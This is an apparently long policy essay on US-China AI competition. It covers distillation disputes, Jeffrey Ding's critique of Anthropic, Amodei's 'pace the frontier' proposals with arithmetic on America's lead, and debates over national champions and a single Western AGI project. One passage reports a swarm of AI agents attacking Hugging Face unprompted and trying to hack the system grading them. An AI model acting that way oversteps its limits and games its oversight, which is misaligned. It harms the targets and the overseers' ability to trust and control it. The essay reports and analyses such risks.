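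But a developer's nationality is a poor substitute for a safety standard. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C. It failed China's DeepSeek, but also the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes the safety frameworks of the leading American companies as having "weak teeth", a problem that keeping China behind would not fix.

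### The dispute over distillation

Anthropic objects to companies that use fake accounts to distil Claude without permission, though developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic told senators Alibaba had run nearly 29 million exchanges since April. By October Anthropic was accusing at least seven Chinese laboratories, and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) also reports an allegation that Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its own customers' questions to Claude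 and showed them Claude's answers.

Others have backed up parts of this. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) describes an official advisory of 8 September. Later that month, OpenAI said it had disrupted a distillation campaign whose core group was linked to Moonshot, which has denied building its models this way. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, carried by The Straits Times, found that Chinese companies and universities widely train models on the outputs of American ones. Reuters also noted that distillation is not illegal and can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for computing power.

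The practice is real, but nobody has shown how much of China's progress depends on it. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much they improved a model. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* cautions that the most recent allegations, about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, rest largely on anonymous sources and statements from American companies.

In July, Chinese officials told American officials that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote an expert formerly at the Chinese company SenseTime who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Others have pointed out that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it had pirated about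 half a million books. Anthropic does look inconsistent, but its treatment of authors doesn't affect whether distillation helps China.

Anthropic says new defences have cut the extraction of Claude's reasoning by 90 to 99 per cent, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. This may soon provide better evidence of how much distillation helped Chinese laboratories. If their models now fall further behind, distillation was probably important. If they keep pace, either it mattered less than Anthropic thought or the laboratories found another source, and IBTimes UK reports claims that they turned to OpenAI. Anthropic achieved the reduction without the law it had wanted, although it says that attackers spread their traffic across several providers and that other companies must help.

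### Jeffrey Ding's criticism

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technology spreads, wrote the sharpest reply to the paper. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, he compared Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma and questioned seven of its assumptions.

Ding first criticized the short time window. He joked that AGI is "always two years away from being two years away", and asked why Amodei's date of 2026 or 2027 had become 2028. This is a little unfair, because Anthropic wrote that it expected transformative AI to have arrived by 2028, which is compatible with 2027. But Ding is right that the date matters for policy. If AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power, export controls could backfire by pushing China to build its own chip industry and supply chains, which later controls couldn't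 reach. Anthropic answered that Beijing was spending heavily on chips long before the controls and still can't make enough of them. This is a good answer for the period up to 2028, but it may not hold if the contest lasts until 2036.

Ding also doubted that armies adopt technology quickly. Anthropic claimed that a government could deploy a new AI capability "in weeks, not years", citing a discussion of the war in Ukraine. Ding replied that people have exaggerated AI's role in drones. He found in his research that electricity took decades to transform armies, and mattered most in communications, transport and logistics.

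The Pentagon's slow move away from Claude mostly supports him. More than six months after Trump's ban, it still had classified work to transfer to other models. If replacing one chatbot with another takes that long, rebuilding an army around AI will take much longer.

Cyberattacks are an exception, because they need little new hardware. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers who had used Claude against about 30 organisations, and it believes they worked for the Chinese state. Chhabra told senators that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Defenders can also move fast with AI. Using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

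Ding's strongest argument is that China adopts new technology slowly. In Anthropic's second scenario, China makes up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster. Ding pointed out that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has strong cloud companies, and that the Chinese military lags in its use of civilian technology. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* also supports this argument, since it found that text and general-assistant services earned Chinese laboratories little at home. But it also found that foreign demand had become their main source of growth, which supports Anthropic's worry about global distribution.

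The diffusion argument is weaker when applied to repression. A government doesn't need thousands of ordinary businesses to adopt AI to watch its citizens, and China has already shown in Xinjiang that it can deploy surveillance quickly where the party cares enough. The argument also weakens Anthropic's good scenario, because if countries take a decade to absorb AI, a lead of 12 to 24 months in models is worth much less to America than Anthropic supposes.

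A reader of ChinAI objected that Ding had dismissed the possibility that AI will soon improve itself very rapidly. Ding did discuss it briefly, describing an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built software without writing any code by hand, but for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's bad work. The reader is right that Ding should have taken the possibility more seriously, because the experiment is one small, early example and AI, unlike electricity, might help people install it.

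Even if AI models improved themselves rapidly, armies and ministries would still take time to reorganise. Models could therefore improve very fast inside the laboratories while everyone else adopts them slowly. In that case, the first to benefit would be the people with access to the newest models, most of whom work for a few American companies.

Finally, Ding objected that Anthropic offered only two scenarios. He thought it was a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to repression around the world, and compared this reasoning to the old belief that the internet would spread democracy. He also noted that products often mix the two countries' technology. The American start-up Perplexity, for example, lets subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic presented the scenarios as hypothetical illustrations, so it did not quite claim that they were the only possibilities.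 But each scenario combines outcomes that need not occur together. America could have much better models while China sells cheaper ones to half the world, or RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) could be right that China may match American models while America keeps far more computing power.

### Abuse by democracies and AI companies

Both scenarios also leave out the possibility that America leads in AI and abuses it. Anthropic did not consider anywhere in the paper that a democratic government or an AI company might abuse AI, and Chhabra did not raise this in his testimony. Anthropic repeated the point that AI may free rulers from depending on human enforcers, but applied it only to authoritarian governments, whereas Amodei had also applied it to democracies. In the good scenario, "a small number of AI labs", all American, have the best models. Amodei had treated such concentration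 as a danger, but the paper presents it as part of the success. Anthropic cited his essay only for AI's expected effects on the economy and society.

The paper may focus on China for innocent reasons. Its subject is competition with China, and readers would not expect a paper on chip exports to cover every danger from AI. Anthropic had addressed the others elsewhere. It was then in court against the US government because it had refused to drop its ban on mass surveillance of Americans, so it clearly still cared about abuse at home. It also wanted to persuade the same administration to tighten chip controls, and warning about American authoritarianism would not have helped.

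This explains most of the omission, but Anthropic did make claims about how democracies would behave. Less than three months after the Pentagon blacklisted it in that dispute, Anthropic wrote that a growing democratic coalition would promote AI that is "protective of civil liberties". It also named resilience as one of the four fronts and could have discussed threats to democratic institutions there, but chose not to focus on that front.

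The omission also affects Anthropic's recommendations. The company wanted democracies to adopt AI faster in both government and business, and Chhabra had specifically wanted the military and intelligence agencies to use the best models. Congress had still not passed the surveillance law that Amodei wanted, and Anthropic did not suggest passing it before agencies adopted more AI.

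## China as the limit on slowing down, June to November 2026

A month after Anthropic published its paper on China, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding rules on companies like Anthropic in a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that the transparency laws Anthropic had supported were no longer enough and that governments should regulate frontier models roughly as they regulate aircraft. An independent tester would check every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the risks were unacceptable, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

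This is a much stronger check than the promises Amodei suggested in January for AI companies, because a regulator could stop Anthropic from selling its most valuable product. But he limited this power to the four dangers, partly to guard against political favouritism, and none of them covers an executive or official who uses a well-behaved model to seize power. He also wrote about blocking "deployment", so it is unclear whether the government could stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

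Amodei discussed the abuse of power separately. He wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk. He also thought anyone facing government action should have AI at least as capable as the government's. For companies, he recommended more separation of power than is usual in business, citing Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

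At the end of the essay, Amodei turned to China and wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He still wanted a coalition of democracies that shared chips and denied them to adversaries, but its members would now have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he proposed at home. His earlier plans had included no such conditions. But he also wrote that each country would keep "full authority over its own affairs", and he didn't explain what the other members would do if the United States broke the rules.

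### The September call to slow down

Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026) quotes Amodei in January as saying "we can't" slow down because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace. In June he was still not asking the industry to slow down, but by 12 September he had changed his mind. "We must slow the pace," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

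Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

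He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and training. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need government help, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
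3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Amodei wanted "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability, so that researchers could learn to make them safe, but he did not want to halt training. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and researchers could have learned little about those dangers by studying them.

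Amodei thought democracies could slow AI development only as far as their lead over China allowed. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes him as saying that pacing would be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If democracies slowed by more than that, he thought, Chinese projects would pull ahead and take the safety risks that American companies were trying to avoid. Even if nothing went wrong, he thought China could then "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

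He therefore wanted the lead to be "as large as possible". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) lists the limits on chips, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds action against distillation and model theft. Anthropic had asked for most of these measures in May.

### How much time a lead buys

If American companies stop improving their models while China continues at its usual speed, the United States stays ahead only if the pause is shorter than its lead. A six-month pause would cut a nine-month lead to three months. If China advanced one and a half times as fast as usual during those six months, it would catch up.

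Nobody knows L exactly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. It adds two months, for a total of about nine, because American companies often keep their best models internal for a while. It also cites an estimate that the American advantage in computing power would be worth about 13 months if Chinese companies couldn't distil American models. The table shows the lead left after a pause for these three figures and for a more pessimistic one. A minus sign means China is ahead.

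| Lead before the pause | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | −3 | −9 |
| 7 months | 4 | 1 | −5 |
| 9 months | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| 13 months | 10 | 7 | 1 |

Using the average estimate of the lead over China can be misleading. If leads of three, nine and 15 months are equally likely, the average is nine, but an eight-month pause still has a one in three chance of putting China ahead. Somebody who refuses to take any chance of that would have to keep any pause under three months, while somebody more afraid of unsafe AI might accept the risk.

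Amodei wanted to slow down rather than stop, but each month gained by slowing uses up as much of America's lead over China as a month gained by stopping. If critical abilities are 12 months away at normal speed, American companies working at half speed take 24 months to reach them. Researchers get an extra year, but China also gains a year on those companies if it doesn't slow down. An "extra year or two" uses up 12 to 24 months of lead, which is as much as the whole lead Anthropic hoped, in its May paper, to have by 2028. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", but that can be true only if the lead grows a lot first or China slows down too.

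If American companies paused, Chinese companies might slow down too, even without intending to. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. They learn from American models, buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, and copy methods that others have proven. IFP estimates that distillation alone gains them about six and a half months. Without new American models to copy, Chinese progress might fall to half its usual speed, and a 12-month pause would then reduce a nine-month American lead to three months. But the slowdown might not last for the whole pause, because Chinese companies would have less to copy as they caught up and more reason to do their own research.

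How much of their lead American companies would lose also depends on how they slow down. IFP estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and that this should give them the 13-month lead. Sixteen is four doublings, so halving American computing power would shorten the lead by a little over three months. Amodei's 2025 estimate that costs fall fourfold each year implies a loss of six months. Companies could instead wait longer to release finished models. That would leave China with less to copy and might preserve the whole lead, but it wouldn't slow progress inside the companies, and their staff would have the best models to themselves for longer.

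A government could also keep deciding that its lead is too small for it to slow down. When Qian asked people in Washington how big a lead the United States needed, nobody had a clear answer. Whenever China's models look weak, people point to its electricity, data or engineers. Qian argues that these advantages matter little during a slowdown. For example, electricity is of little use without chips, and of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

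Officials could avoid this problem by saying in advance how large a lead over China they would need before slowing down, and who would measure it. Measuring it would be hard, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can really measure the frontier. Still, a rough threshold would be better than none, because without one officials could call any lead too small.

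### What would follow if China led

All of this assumes that losing the lead would be a disaster. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserted the danger more than he demonstrated it. Bauschard asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots and factories.

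This is a good objection to a claim about any lead, however small. Amodei's comparison with swordsmen was about a three-year gap, while in the table a 12-month pause that starts with a seven-month lead leaves China five months ahead. Five months of ordinary progress would probably not let China dominate anyone. But a five-month lead could grow if AI soon builds better AI by itself, a process Amodei thought in September was starting. His claim about military domination depends on that process much more than he acknowledged.

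Bauschard also argues that Amodei, after warning that AI may escape human control, assumes it will obey governments when he discusses China. This criticism is unfair, because Amodei named loss of control as the first danger of a Chinese lead. A better objection is that a very large American lead could also be dangerous. If Beijing thought American companies were about to gain a lasting advantage, it might attack Taiwan or sabotage American AI first, so a lead "as large as possible" may not be the safest.

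### Which competitor sets the limit

A company that slows down alone has to worry about its American rivals before China. Suppose Anthropic is one month ahead of OpenAI and nine months ahead of the best Chinese company. If Anthropic pauses for three months and OpenAI doesn't, OpenAI overtakes it and Anthropic loses customers. The democracies lose very little, because the United States is still eight months ahead of China. China becomes the limit only when all the leading American companies slow down together.

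Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The competitor does not have to be Chinese, so competition from OpenAI could excuse Anthropic from pausing even if every autocracy were years behind.

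Anthropic could reasonably say that nobody is safer if it pauses and a less careful company takes its place. That is a reason, unrelated to autocracy, for a law that makes all American companies slow down at once, which is roughly what Amodei's second step required. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", but voters have much less reason to protect the companies' commercial advantage than the country's lead.

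Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He suggested legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also pace the frontier and set "speed limits" to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. Such a law would limit Anthropic's American rivals as well as Anthropic. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first, but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He made no exception for competitors continuing to build AI, though only Anthropic would decide when the promise applied.

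### How others responded

Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he named the two main risks as losing control of AI and too much power in the hands of one person or company. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* correctly notes that neither man had endorsed the whole plan. Altman's promise covered only its first step, which needs no agreement about speed.

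Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that he gave Meta's delay of a model as an example. A company can delay a product by itself, but if its rivals use the delay to get ahead, it has a reason not to delay again.

WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. He shared Amodei's premise that a Chinese lead would be terrible, but in effect he ruled out any slowdown, however large the American lead. Amodei had hoped to use that lead to gain time for safety, while Trump wanted to keep all of it. Anyone who warns a president that falling behind would be a catastrophe risks having him accept the warning and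 ignore the case for slowing down.

The Chinese government was no more receptive. Its foreign ministry accused Amodei of "fearmongering". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes *China Daily*'s complaint that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". The complaint misrepresents the third step, which depends on China's cooperation. Speaking to WYSO, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised the harder question of what cooperation would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to computing power.

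The New Indian Express makes a related point with a mathematical model of a two-country race. In one version, the leader pauses while the other country sprints to overtake it. The country behind stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it gets fewer chips. Amodei spent three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about incidents with Beijing. Fewer chips would still slow China's sprint, which helps in the calculation above, but wouldn't make China want to stop.

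### Talks between the United States and China

US and Chinese delegations were already discussing AI at a summit in Beijing in May, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. He thought China was interested because the United States was ahead.

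In September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", Axios and Reuters reported. Another exchange was due by November. The incident channel may stop a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, but it doesn't slow AI development. When Amodei wrote his sequel at the end of November, the steps he praised were still those from September.

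An agreement about speed would be much harder to verify. Amodei's model for a speed limit was the Cold War agreements on nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles but can't show what a data centre is doing. Evaluators inside the companies might be able to tell, but China would have to admit them to its laboratories too.

How much this matters depends on how long a slowdown needs to last. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. If he is right, it hardly matters whether the lead is seven months or 13. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United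 States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei thought the right choices could make the risks "very small", but Zvi Mowshowitz complains, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei asserted this more than he argued for it.

### Whether the public agreed to any of this

Some critics think this debate should start earlier, with whether the public consents to the technology. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, makes the same objection to Amodei, who had written in November that AI needs "to be governed by legitimate democratic processes". Lovely argues that, for a technology this important, such a process would start by deciding whether to build it at all. Nobody voted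 for AI that replaces human labour, and he doubts that any public would.

The usual reply is that people rarely vote on new technologies, and that legislators can forbid one if voters want them to. This reply is weaker for AI than for most inventions, because Amodei himself compares AI to nuclear weapons and thinks it might replace human labour in general. But Lovely has no direct evidence of how people would vote. Voters who tell pollsters that AI will do more harm than good might still choose to build it if they believed China would do so anyway.

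Lovely also thinks Amodei would never fully submit to any government. Amodei's record is better than that suggests, since in June he asked for a regulator that could block his own models. When CBS asked in September whether he would hand the technology over to the government, he said he would accept "some kind of joint governance" by several elected governments, because one government could abuse AI as easily as one company. But he expected joint governance to take years and thought models could develop dangerous abilities much sooner.

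His second step raises the same problem. He wanted companies to agree on voluntary standards while governments worked on laws. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all. If a few companies agree on how fast AI advances, they are deciding for everyone else, even if they choose a cautious speed.

Amodei wrote in September that society must have a say in "how this technology is used", which assumes that somebody will build it. China is his strongest reason for that assumption, because an American vote against powerful AI would not bind Beijing. Voters can weigh that argument themselves, but nobody has yet asked them whether the danger from China justifies the project or whether they would prefer a long pause and a serious attempt at a treaty.

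## Whether democracies need a few very large AI firms

A democracy could lead in AI with three giant companies, thirty smaller ones or a government laboratory. Mark Zuckerberg was prepared to argue that America needed its largest technology companies when he testified to the US Senate on 10 April 2018. His notes, which were photographed, warned against breaking up Facebook and called American technology companies a "key asset for America", according to Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018).

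Zuckerberg's spoken remarks about China were milder. According to the U.S. Senate record, Senator Orrin Hatch asked which laws would help after the leak of Facebook users' data. Zuckerberg suggested that companies explain simply what they do with data, that people have complete control over what they share, and that the law leave room for innovation. He warned about Chinese competitors in face recognition to argue for a lighter rule rather than none, and he conceded that companies should get users' special consent for it.

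Senator Dan Sullivan tried to help Mark Zuckerberg by suggesting that only America could have produced Facebook. Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* reports that Zuckerberg replied that there were "some very strong Chinese internet companies". Sullivan laughed and told him he was supposed to say yes, according to Fortune (2018). Sullivan was praising a country where a student can start a company that becomes very large. That is a reason to keep markets open to new companies, which may mean restraining Facebook itself.

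Zuckerberg's notes contain a short version of the national champion argument. In full, it goes roughly like this:

1. Frontier AI takes so much capital that only very large firms, or firms they fund, can build it.
2. Scale makes AI cheaper, because a firm trains a model once and can then sell it to any number of customers.
3. Chinese rivals have their government's support.
4. Limits on the large American firms would leave them with less to invest, and nobody else would make up the difference.
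5. Such limits would therefore weaken the United States against China.

The fourth premise covers measures with very different effects. Dividing a company's data centres among five owners might greatly slow its research, but requiring it to admit auditors would hardly slow it. The argument also assumes that whatever strengthens the company strengthens the country.

### The case for scale

*Why Big Tech Matters for National Security* (2025), by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, estimates that the five largest American technology companies spend over $150 billion a year on research, more than any country except the United States and China. The comparison is a little unfair, since much of the money goes to things other than AI. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, 77 per cent more than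 the year before. By comparison, Eric Schmidt's commission proposed $40 billion to expand federal AI research in 2021, which already looked like a lot of public money.

The point about cost is also sound. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and 100 million people pay to use it. If one firm serves them all, training costs $100 per customer. If ten firms each train such a model and divide the customers equally, it costs $1,000 per customer. Each of the ten could spend a tenth as much, but then all their models would be worse. Competition may still be worth paying for, because a single firm could charge far more than its costs.

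The premise about China is only partly true. The Chinese government supports its AI industry, but it has also taken antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent, and several Chinese companies compete to build the best models. China's progress is therefore poor evidence that a country has to protect one or two large companies.

### Aschenbrenner's argument for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the case for scale much further in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027. Amadori and colleagues quote his claim that if AI then improved itself very quickly, "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

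He predicted that the US government would therefore take charge of AGI by about 2027 or 2028, much as it had run the Manhattan Project. The leading researchers would work at a secure site, and private companies would take part through contracts or a joint venture. He thought a start-up could not keep its secrets from Chinese spies and should not command weapons that could decide a war. A single project with a safe lead could also slow down at the most dangerous moment, whereas competing companies might not dare to. Once America was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal. China would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence in return for a share of its peaceful benefits and a promise that America would not interfere in its affairs.

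If a lead of a few months could decide who dominates the world, that is a poor argument for leaving the leading private AI firms alone. A company's executives should not control such a lead simply because they got there first. Aschenbrenner preferred government control because the government has courts, elections and an established chain of command. But the president heads that chain of command, and research on AI-enabled coups describes how a president with obedient AI systems could escape the checks that courts and elections provide.

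### Why critics think champions weaken a country

In *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech*, the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman (2020) argued that this reasoning was backwards. He first denied that the tech giants were competing with China on America's behalf. Google had announced an AI centre in Beijing, Microsoft had made a version of Windows for the Chinese government, and Apple had moved its Chinese users' cloud data to China. China expects companies to share useful technology with its army, so an American firm there might help the army without knowing it. A firm that depends on Chinese customers might also lobby Washington for what Beijing wants.

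Facebook was blocked in China, but Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive of the company, told senators in April 2025 that it had worked "hand in glove" with the Communist Party to build censorship tools. Meta disputes her account. Critics on the right as well as the left object to large technology companies' ties to China. *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring* (Ellis and Frederick, 2022), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that these ties disqualify the companies as national champions.

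Such ties are a reason to break up large firms only if smaller ones would have fewer of them. Sitaraman thought that in a market with many firms, some would stay out of China. He considered whether rich monopolists could afford to ignore China while small firms with thin margins could not, but rejected the idea because the giants of 2020 were eager to expand there. The evidence is more mixed now. Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, lobbied to keep selling to China, while Anthropic, which builds models, has stopped serving companies that Chinese firms control.

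His other main argument was that competition produces more innovation. The US government pursued an antitrust case against IBM for more than a decade, while Japan protected its leading electronics firms. IBM became cautious, which left room for Microsoft, Apple and others. A protected firm may instead suppress inventions, as AT&T did. Its engineers developed recording devices in the 1930s that could have become answering machines, but its managers held the devices back because they feared people would use the telephone less.

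Lina Khan also used the example of IBM when she spoke against national champions in March 2024, while she chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law. In *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, Khan (2024) asked her audience to imagine that the government had protected IBM and AT&T from competition, so that today's giants never got started. Sitaraman had thanked Khan for comments on his essay, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

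The history is encouraging for supporters of antitrust, but it doesn't show that the lawsuits led to the personal computer or that protection caused Japan's decline. Starting a software company in the 1970s also took very little money, whereas a newcomer who wants to train a frontier model needs funding for a data centre.

Sitaraman anticipated this objection. He replied that the companies would still be very large after a break-up, since Facebook would have billions of users without Instagram and WhatsApp. He also wanted the government to spend much more on research and to create a shared, privacy-protected collection of data for training AI. The first reply still holds for a break-up that separates lines of business but keeps the data centres together. The second is weaker now, because matching the companies' spending would take hundreds of billions of dollars a year. However, Anthropic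 raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, so an AI developer can raise large sums from investors without belonging to a technology giant.

Khan also argued that relying on one supplier is dangerous. In 2021 a spark destroyed the only American factory making black powder, which the army needs for mortar shells and Tomahawk missiles. Her main example was Boeing, which became the only American maker of large passenger aircraft when it bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Khan said Boeing then cut its skilled workforce and spent less on research than Airbus, its European rival. Boeing also gave Beijing influence in Washington, because China made aircraft orders depend on matters such as whether America kept its warships out of the Taiwan Strait.

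The Lexington Institute's *Lina Khan's "National Champions" Canard* accuses her of attacking leading companies for being national champions, but she mostly criticized governments for protecting them. A better objection to her argument is that Boeing had no domestic competitor left, while America has several frontier AI developers. Boeing's decline is strong evidence against merging those developers into one, but weaker evidence about whether four very large companies are too few.

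AI developers may also be less independent than they appear from a simple count. In January 2025 the FTC's staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The investors had received financial stakes, some consultation or control rights, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff worried that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch providers and for other start-ups to get computing power and engineers.

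The report did not find that the partnerships broke the law, and without them OpenAI and Anthropic might never have been able to compete with Google. The report supports the premise that frontier AI needs a great deal of capital. It also shows why the companies supplying this capital need watching, since Amazon or Google could gain influence over several developers at once.

Some writers have looked for a compromise. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) suggested distinguishing a firm's size from illegal conduct against competitors, and designing any break-up to avoid damaging national security. Laskai and Foster (2024) accept that very large firms give a country scale and global influence, but warn that unaccountable private power can weaken democracy. Some compromise of this kind seems right, since a government can value a large company's data centres and still enforce the law against it.

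### One Western project or several

The United States could gain more scale by merging all its leading AI projects. Davidson and Hadshar, who also worked on the coup research, examined this option in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Their best guess was that centralising would be "probably net bad", though they were very unsure.

They expected a single project to reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Regulation could slow several companies too, and competitors sometimes push each other to be safer, for example by looking for faults in each other's systems. A single project could either ease or worsen the race with China. Pooling chips would speed up American research, and a larger lead would leave more time to pause. But China might centralise in response, or try to slow America down by blockading Taiwan. A single project could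 also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. If the government had created it to beat China, politicians might find it harder to pause even with a big lead.

A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help with security, but spies would try harder to get in. Davidson and Hadshar thought the government could instead provide strong security for several projects, or require the projects to provide it themselves.

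They were more confident that centralising would concentrate power. With no competitor, fewer outsiders would have the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing, so a secret loyalty would be easier to hide. The project would have less reason to sell its best models, and everyone else would fall further behind. It would also work more closely with the president, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that after a large enough burst of AI progress, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

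A government could try to prevent this with rules. It might limit the central project to basic training and safety tests, and require it to share nearly up-to-date models with companies that would adapt and sell them. Davidson and Hadshar worry that officials could abandon such rules whenever they liked. Without competitors to threaten its survival, a monopoly would sell good products only as long as somebody forced it to.

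*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why it would be hard for the United States to convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to crush them. The promise would have to hold after AI had made breaking it far more rewarding, and after different people had taken office. A central AI project's promises to its own citizens have the same two problems. Unlike foreign governments, citizens can vote and sue, but a project powerful enough to ignore a foreign army might also be able to ignore court rulings.

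Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the main reason for governments to race to superintelligence also makes the race dangerous to democracy. Governments would race because they expected the winner to gain a decisive military advantage. If they are right, a leading government's rivals have a strong reason to attack before it wins, a hurried project is more likely to lose control of the AI, and whoever runs a successful project will have overwhelming power at home as well as abroad.

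Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China are in a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it could be confident that the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by racing whatever the other did. If they are right, better ways of checking what the other side is doing could stop the race, provided both governments take the dangers seriously. If the Chinese government thought superintelligence would be easy to control, it might still prefer to win.

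Keeping the projects private might do little to reassure China. Patell and Guest cite a finding that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private firm, as an extension of American state power. The stronger reason to have several projects is to preserve checks on power at home.

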